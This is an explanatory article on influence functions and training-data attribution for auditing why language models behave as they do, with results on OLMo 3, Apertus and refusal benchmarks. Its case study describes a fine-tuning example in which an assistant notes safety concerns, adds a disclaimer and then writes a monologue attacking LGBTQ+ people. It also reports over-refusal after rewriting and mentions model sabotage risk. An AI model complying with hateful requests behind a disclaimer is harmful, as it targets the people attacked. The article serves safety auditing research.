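1. Choose a behaviour and express it as a number, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of refusals.
2. Compute the gradient of that number at the final model's parameters.
3. Compute the gradient of each training example's loss at the same parameters and store it in compressed form.
4. Multiply the behaviour's gradient by an approximate inverse Hessian and take the inner product with each stored gradient.
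5. Sort the training examples by this score and read the ones at the top.
6. Remove or edit those examples, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again.

The auditor has to do step 3 only once per model. The first five steps produce a hypothesis, and the sixth tests it. Without that test a ranking can mislead, because it always has a top example, even if the auditor searched only the data from the last stage of training and the model learned the behaviour earlier.

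### Storing millions of gradients

Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. They recomputed the training gradients instead of storing them, and compressed the gradients of the behaviours so that one pass through the training data could trace many behaviours. According to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, when Grosse's team read the highest-scoring training examples, the scores seemed to reflect surface features of the text more than its meaning.

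Recomputing gradients is slow, but storing them in full is impractical. One example's gradient takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). At the same precision, the gradients of 3.8 million examples for a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 530 million gigabytes.

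LoRIF, the method that Li and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small, reduces the storage needed in two ways. In each layer, an example's gradient is a matrix with one entry per weight. LoRIF multiplies this matrix by random matrices to get a smaller one, then approximates the smaller one as the product of two vectors, so a 100-by-100 matrix takes up 200 numbers instead of 10,000. For the Hessian, LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the training gradients vary most, so it doesn't have to store the full matrix.

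In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the two-vector approximation captures only about 31% to 39% of the squared size of the compressed gradients. But the space it saves allows much milder random compression, which improves the scores more than the approximation harms them.

Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on OLMo 3 and on Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters. Retraining either model would have taken too much compute, so they used the tail-patch score instead. To compute it, they trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the chosen response rose.

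| Model and number of examples | Method | Storage (GiB) | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, 2.2 million | LoGRA | 1,639 | 782 seconds | 0.55 |
| OLMo 3 7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, small version | 81 | 36 seconds | 0.50 |
| OLMo 3 7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, large version | 647 | 470 seconds | 0.99 |
| Apertus 70B, 3.8 million | LoGRA | 1,815 | 1,088 seconds | 0.18 |
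| Apertus 70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, small version | 334 | 223 seconds | 0.26 |
| Apertus 70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, large version | 1,335 | 844 seconds | 0.39 |

On OLMo 3, the small version of LoRIF nearly matches LoGRA with a twentieth of the storage. Computing the gradients still took about three days for OLMo 3 and eight for Apertus. The examples were all sample conversations used for supervised fine-tuning, rather than text from the far larger collections used in pretraining.

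Heo and colleagues compress further by storing only the sign of each coordinate, plus a shared scale for each part of the network. On OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, their method used less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. That test compared the scores with an uncompressed influence calculation, so it shows that the compression loses little, but not that the scores predict the results of retraining. On GPT-2, which they could retrain, their method predicted those results better than the other compression methods that used 16 times the storage.

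Another approach avoids computing gradients for the training examples. The influence formula is symmetric, so to a first approximation, training on an example changes the loss on an output by as much as training on the output changes the loss on the example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry. It trains the finished model for ten steps to make a generated text more likely and, separately, for ten steps to make it less likely, then ranks the training examples by how much their losses differ between the two resulting models. This requires a new pass through the training data for every output. The ranking also ignores the direction of the difference, so it mixes examples that made the output more likely with examples that made it less likely.

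### Whether the top examples matter

The most direct tests remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model, and so far they have mostly used small models. In Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, deleting the top 128 of 232,585 sequences raised a query's perplexity by about 0.9 on average, or 0.007 per sequence. Deleting the next 2,197 added only about 0.0009 per sequence, which is consistent with the ranking putting the most important examples first. The test shows that the deleted sequences mattered jointly, but it doesn't show whether any one of them was necessary. It also doesn't distinguish the ranking method from LoGRA, since deleting LoGRA's top 128 sequences had almost the same effect.

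Berdoz and colleagues ran a smaller test on a GPT-2-style model they trained on literary texts. For each of four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and retrained the model. The loss on those texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by keyword search, text similarity or TrackStar, another influence method. This evidence is preliminary because the test covered only four texts.

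A training example can look relevant and still have little effect. Li and colleagues used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, the relevance of each method's top-ranked training example for each of 1,000 OLMo 3 queries. RepSim, which selects examples with similar internal representations, averaged 2.83, higher than LoGRA's 2.49. But its tail-patch score was only 0.14%, about a quarter of LoGRA's. LoRIF did best on both measures, with an average relevance of 3.04, although its top-ranked example was still rated completely irrelevant for 18% of the queries.

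However, simple text matching sometimes does well. For generated sentences about Wikipedia subjects, Berdoz and colleagues found that one training step on the top result from BM25, a standard keyword search, changed the sentence's probability by 159% on average, compared with 134% for the top result from their own method. Their method did much better for literary style, where the influence is probably spread over many passages. A step on its top 20 passages changed the probability by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25.

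### A safety case study

Li and colleagues also searched OLMo 3's fine-tuning data for examples that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries but RepSim did not retrieve. In one example, the user asks for a monologue attacking LGBTQ+ people, spoken by a character in a fictional future where such speech is acceptable. The assistant considers the safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then writes the monologue.

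The queries that led to this example did not resemble it. They included requests to write about the psychological effects of verbal abuse, to analyse a legal case about negligence and to handle inappropriate family relationships. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a general pattern of identifying a concern, adding a disclaimer and complying anyway. They propose replacing such responses with refusals and then testing the model again.

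They did not retrain OLMo 3 with the example removed or rewritten, so it is unknown whether either change would make the model behave differently. Their evidence of an effect comes from the tail-patch score, which measures what happens when a model trains on examples again, rather than what would have happened without them.

The high ranking has other possible explanations. An example with an unusually large gradient can score highly for many unrelated queries, and Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same length to prevent this. If the example did teach the pattern, others among the 2.2 million probably did too, and deleting it might change very little. The case study found an example that a safety team would want to read, but it did not establish that the example caused the model's behaviour.

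### What influence scores retrieve

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues confirmed by retraining that a model had learned a grammatical pattern or fact from particular sentences, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained that pattern or fact.

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
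| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

These figures come from a favourable test, because the researchers ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct and incorrect versions. An auditor investigating an unexpected behaviour may not have both versions. For the reflexive pronouns, BM25 found sentences with the property every time, because the pronoun alone identifies them.

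Some sentences without the property could still have helped. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to their rescaling of gradients, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

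The retraining results suggest that sentences that do not state the fact are not always errors. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data supported. A second model, trained without the sentences that mentioned both halves of those facts, still knew about 400 of them. A model can often get a fact right without any sentence that states it, by guessing from related text. The researchers used only one seed, so the exact counts are uncertain.

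### Facts that many documents repeat

Influence methods also struggle when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, October 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. No other data could have taught the model these facts, so the researchers knew exactly which documents each method should find. They increased the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured the share of them each method found.

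TRAK's share fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's from 70% to 45%. Most of the other gradient methods did poorly throughout. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to averaging. A document's score combines the scores of all its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, although only a few of them may state the fact. The usual training loss also gives the important tokens very little weight once the model has learned them. If the model gives a token probability p, then

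gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so a token that states a well-learned fact contributes almost nothing, while surprising but irrelevant tokens dominate the score. The researchers removed the factor by using the loss on the right-hand side, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised the share recovered by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. Either change alone raised it to only about a third.

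A low score for a repeated document isn't necessarily wrong, though, because deleting one of 50 documents that state the same fact has almost no effect. The benchmark tests whether a method finds all the documents that state the fact, which is closer to predicting the effect of deleting all 50. Real training uses the loss that includes the factor 1 − p, so a score without that factor no longer estimates the effect of deleting one document.

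The altered score may still be more useful to an auditor, since it is better at finding groups of documents that matter. Yu and colleagues tested this on an existing set of factual questions by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. With the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 40% when they chose documents with the altered version of TRAK and by 8% with the original. For EK-FAC, the new loss and token selection together increased the fall from 30% to 46%.

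### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Experiments by Luo and colleagues in September 2026 raised a more serious difficulty. Rewriting influential examples had a much stronger effect than deleting them or doubling their weight. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

After testing unanswerable questions, the researchers repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the results on a benchmark of harmful jailbreak prompts, where a higher score is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

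| Change to the chosen examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples in the first column gave the same result as deleting those in the second, so the scores did not predict the effect of deletion. If they had, the first deletion would have made the model less safe and the second would have made it safer. Rewriting examples changed the model far more than deleting them, but rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the highest-scoring ones. The ranking mattered more on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where the model's score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 after the highest-scoring examples were rewritten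 and to 0.631 after random ones were.

Luo and colleagues improved safety by rewriting the highest-scoring examples to refuse, but the model then wrongly refused more harmless requests. Its score on XSTest, which checks for such refusals, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

If an auditor rewrites an example in the sixth step, the model learns something new from it, so a later change in behaviour does not show that the original example caused the old behaviour. The same would apply if someone replaced the monologue in the OLMo 3 case study with a refusal and the model improved. Deleting the example is the better test of cause, but it may show no effect if the model learns the same thing from other examples. The auditor would then need to find and delete the whole group.

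### When a model's actions shape its later data

All of these methods assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning and other training where a model learns from the results of its own actions, because changing the model changes its later actions and therefore its later training data.

Suppose a chatbot is learning whether to give short or long answers, and most users prefer short ones. It starts by giving short answers 60% of the time. One unusual user complains about a short answer, which lowers the figure to 50%. The chatbot then gives a long answer and gets a terrible rating, which raises the figure to 80%. Suppose also that without the complaint, it would have given another short answer, received mild approval and ended at 65%. The complaint therefore raised the final figure by 15 points, because it led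 the chatbot to try a long answer, which drew a more informative rating. But if an auditor cancels the effect of the complaint and replays the rest of the log, including the long answer, the figure ends at 90%, so the complaint seems to have lowered it by 10 points.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that these two calculations can have opposite signs even in a problem with only two rounds. The full effect of an example equals the average replay effect plus a correction for how the altered model changes the probability of each possible future. In general, an auditor can't work out this correction from replays, even with the replay result and original probability of every possible future.

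Logs can be enough to estimate how an altered model would affect later data if the model affects that data only through its choice of actions and the auditor can calculate the probability of each choice. The auditor reweights each logged future using these probabilities. For instance, if the original model chose a logged reply with probability 0.2 and the altered model would choose it with probability 0.3, that future counts 1.5 times as much. The method fails if the altered model would do things that the original never did, or if the model's behaviour affects who uses it or what they ask in unmeasured ways.

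When the learning rate is small and no action is close to certain or impossible, the error from simple replay is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate. Rege's examples are simple choices between two options, so they don't show how large the error is for language models.

### What an auditor needs

The access an auditor needs depends on how much the audit is meant to establish.

| Aim | What the auditor needs |
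|---|---|
| Rank examples by influence on the final model | Final weights and the training examples as the model saw them |
| Follow an example's effect through training | The above, plus saved checkpoints or a record of the updates |
| Test the top examples by removal or editing | Training data, starting weights, code and settings, and enough computing power to retrain |
| Trace behaviour learned from the model's own actions | Logs with the probability of each action, or the ability to collect new data |

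None of these can be done with only chat or ordinary API access to a model. Li and colleagues could study OLMo 3 and Apertus because the developers have published the weights and the fine-tuning data. For a private model, the developer could run the calculation and show the auditor only the top examples. The auditor would then have to trust that the search covered all the data, because any examples the developer left out would not appear in the ranking.

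Outside auditors have received some private material. When METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided unredacted copies of the report and a draft internal review, along with sample data from earlier alignment assessments of its Claude 4 models. The sample data were records of tests, not training examples. In July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions outside investigators should answer after an AI agent acts against human intentions, and the access they might need. It is not publicly clear whether any outside auditor has received the training data of a leading commercial model.
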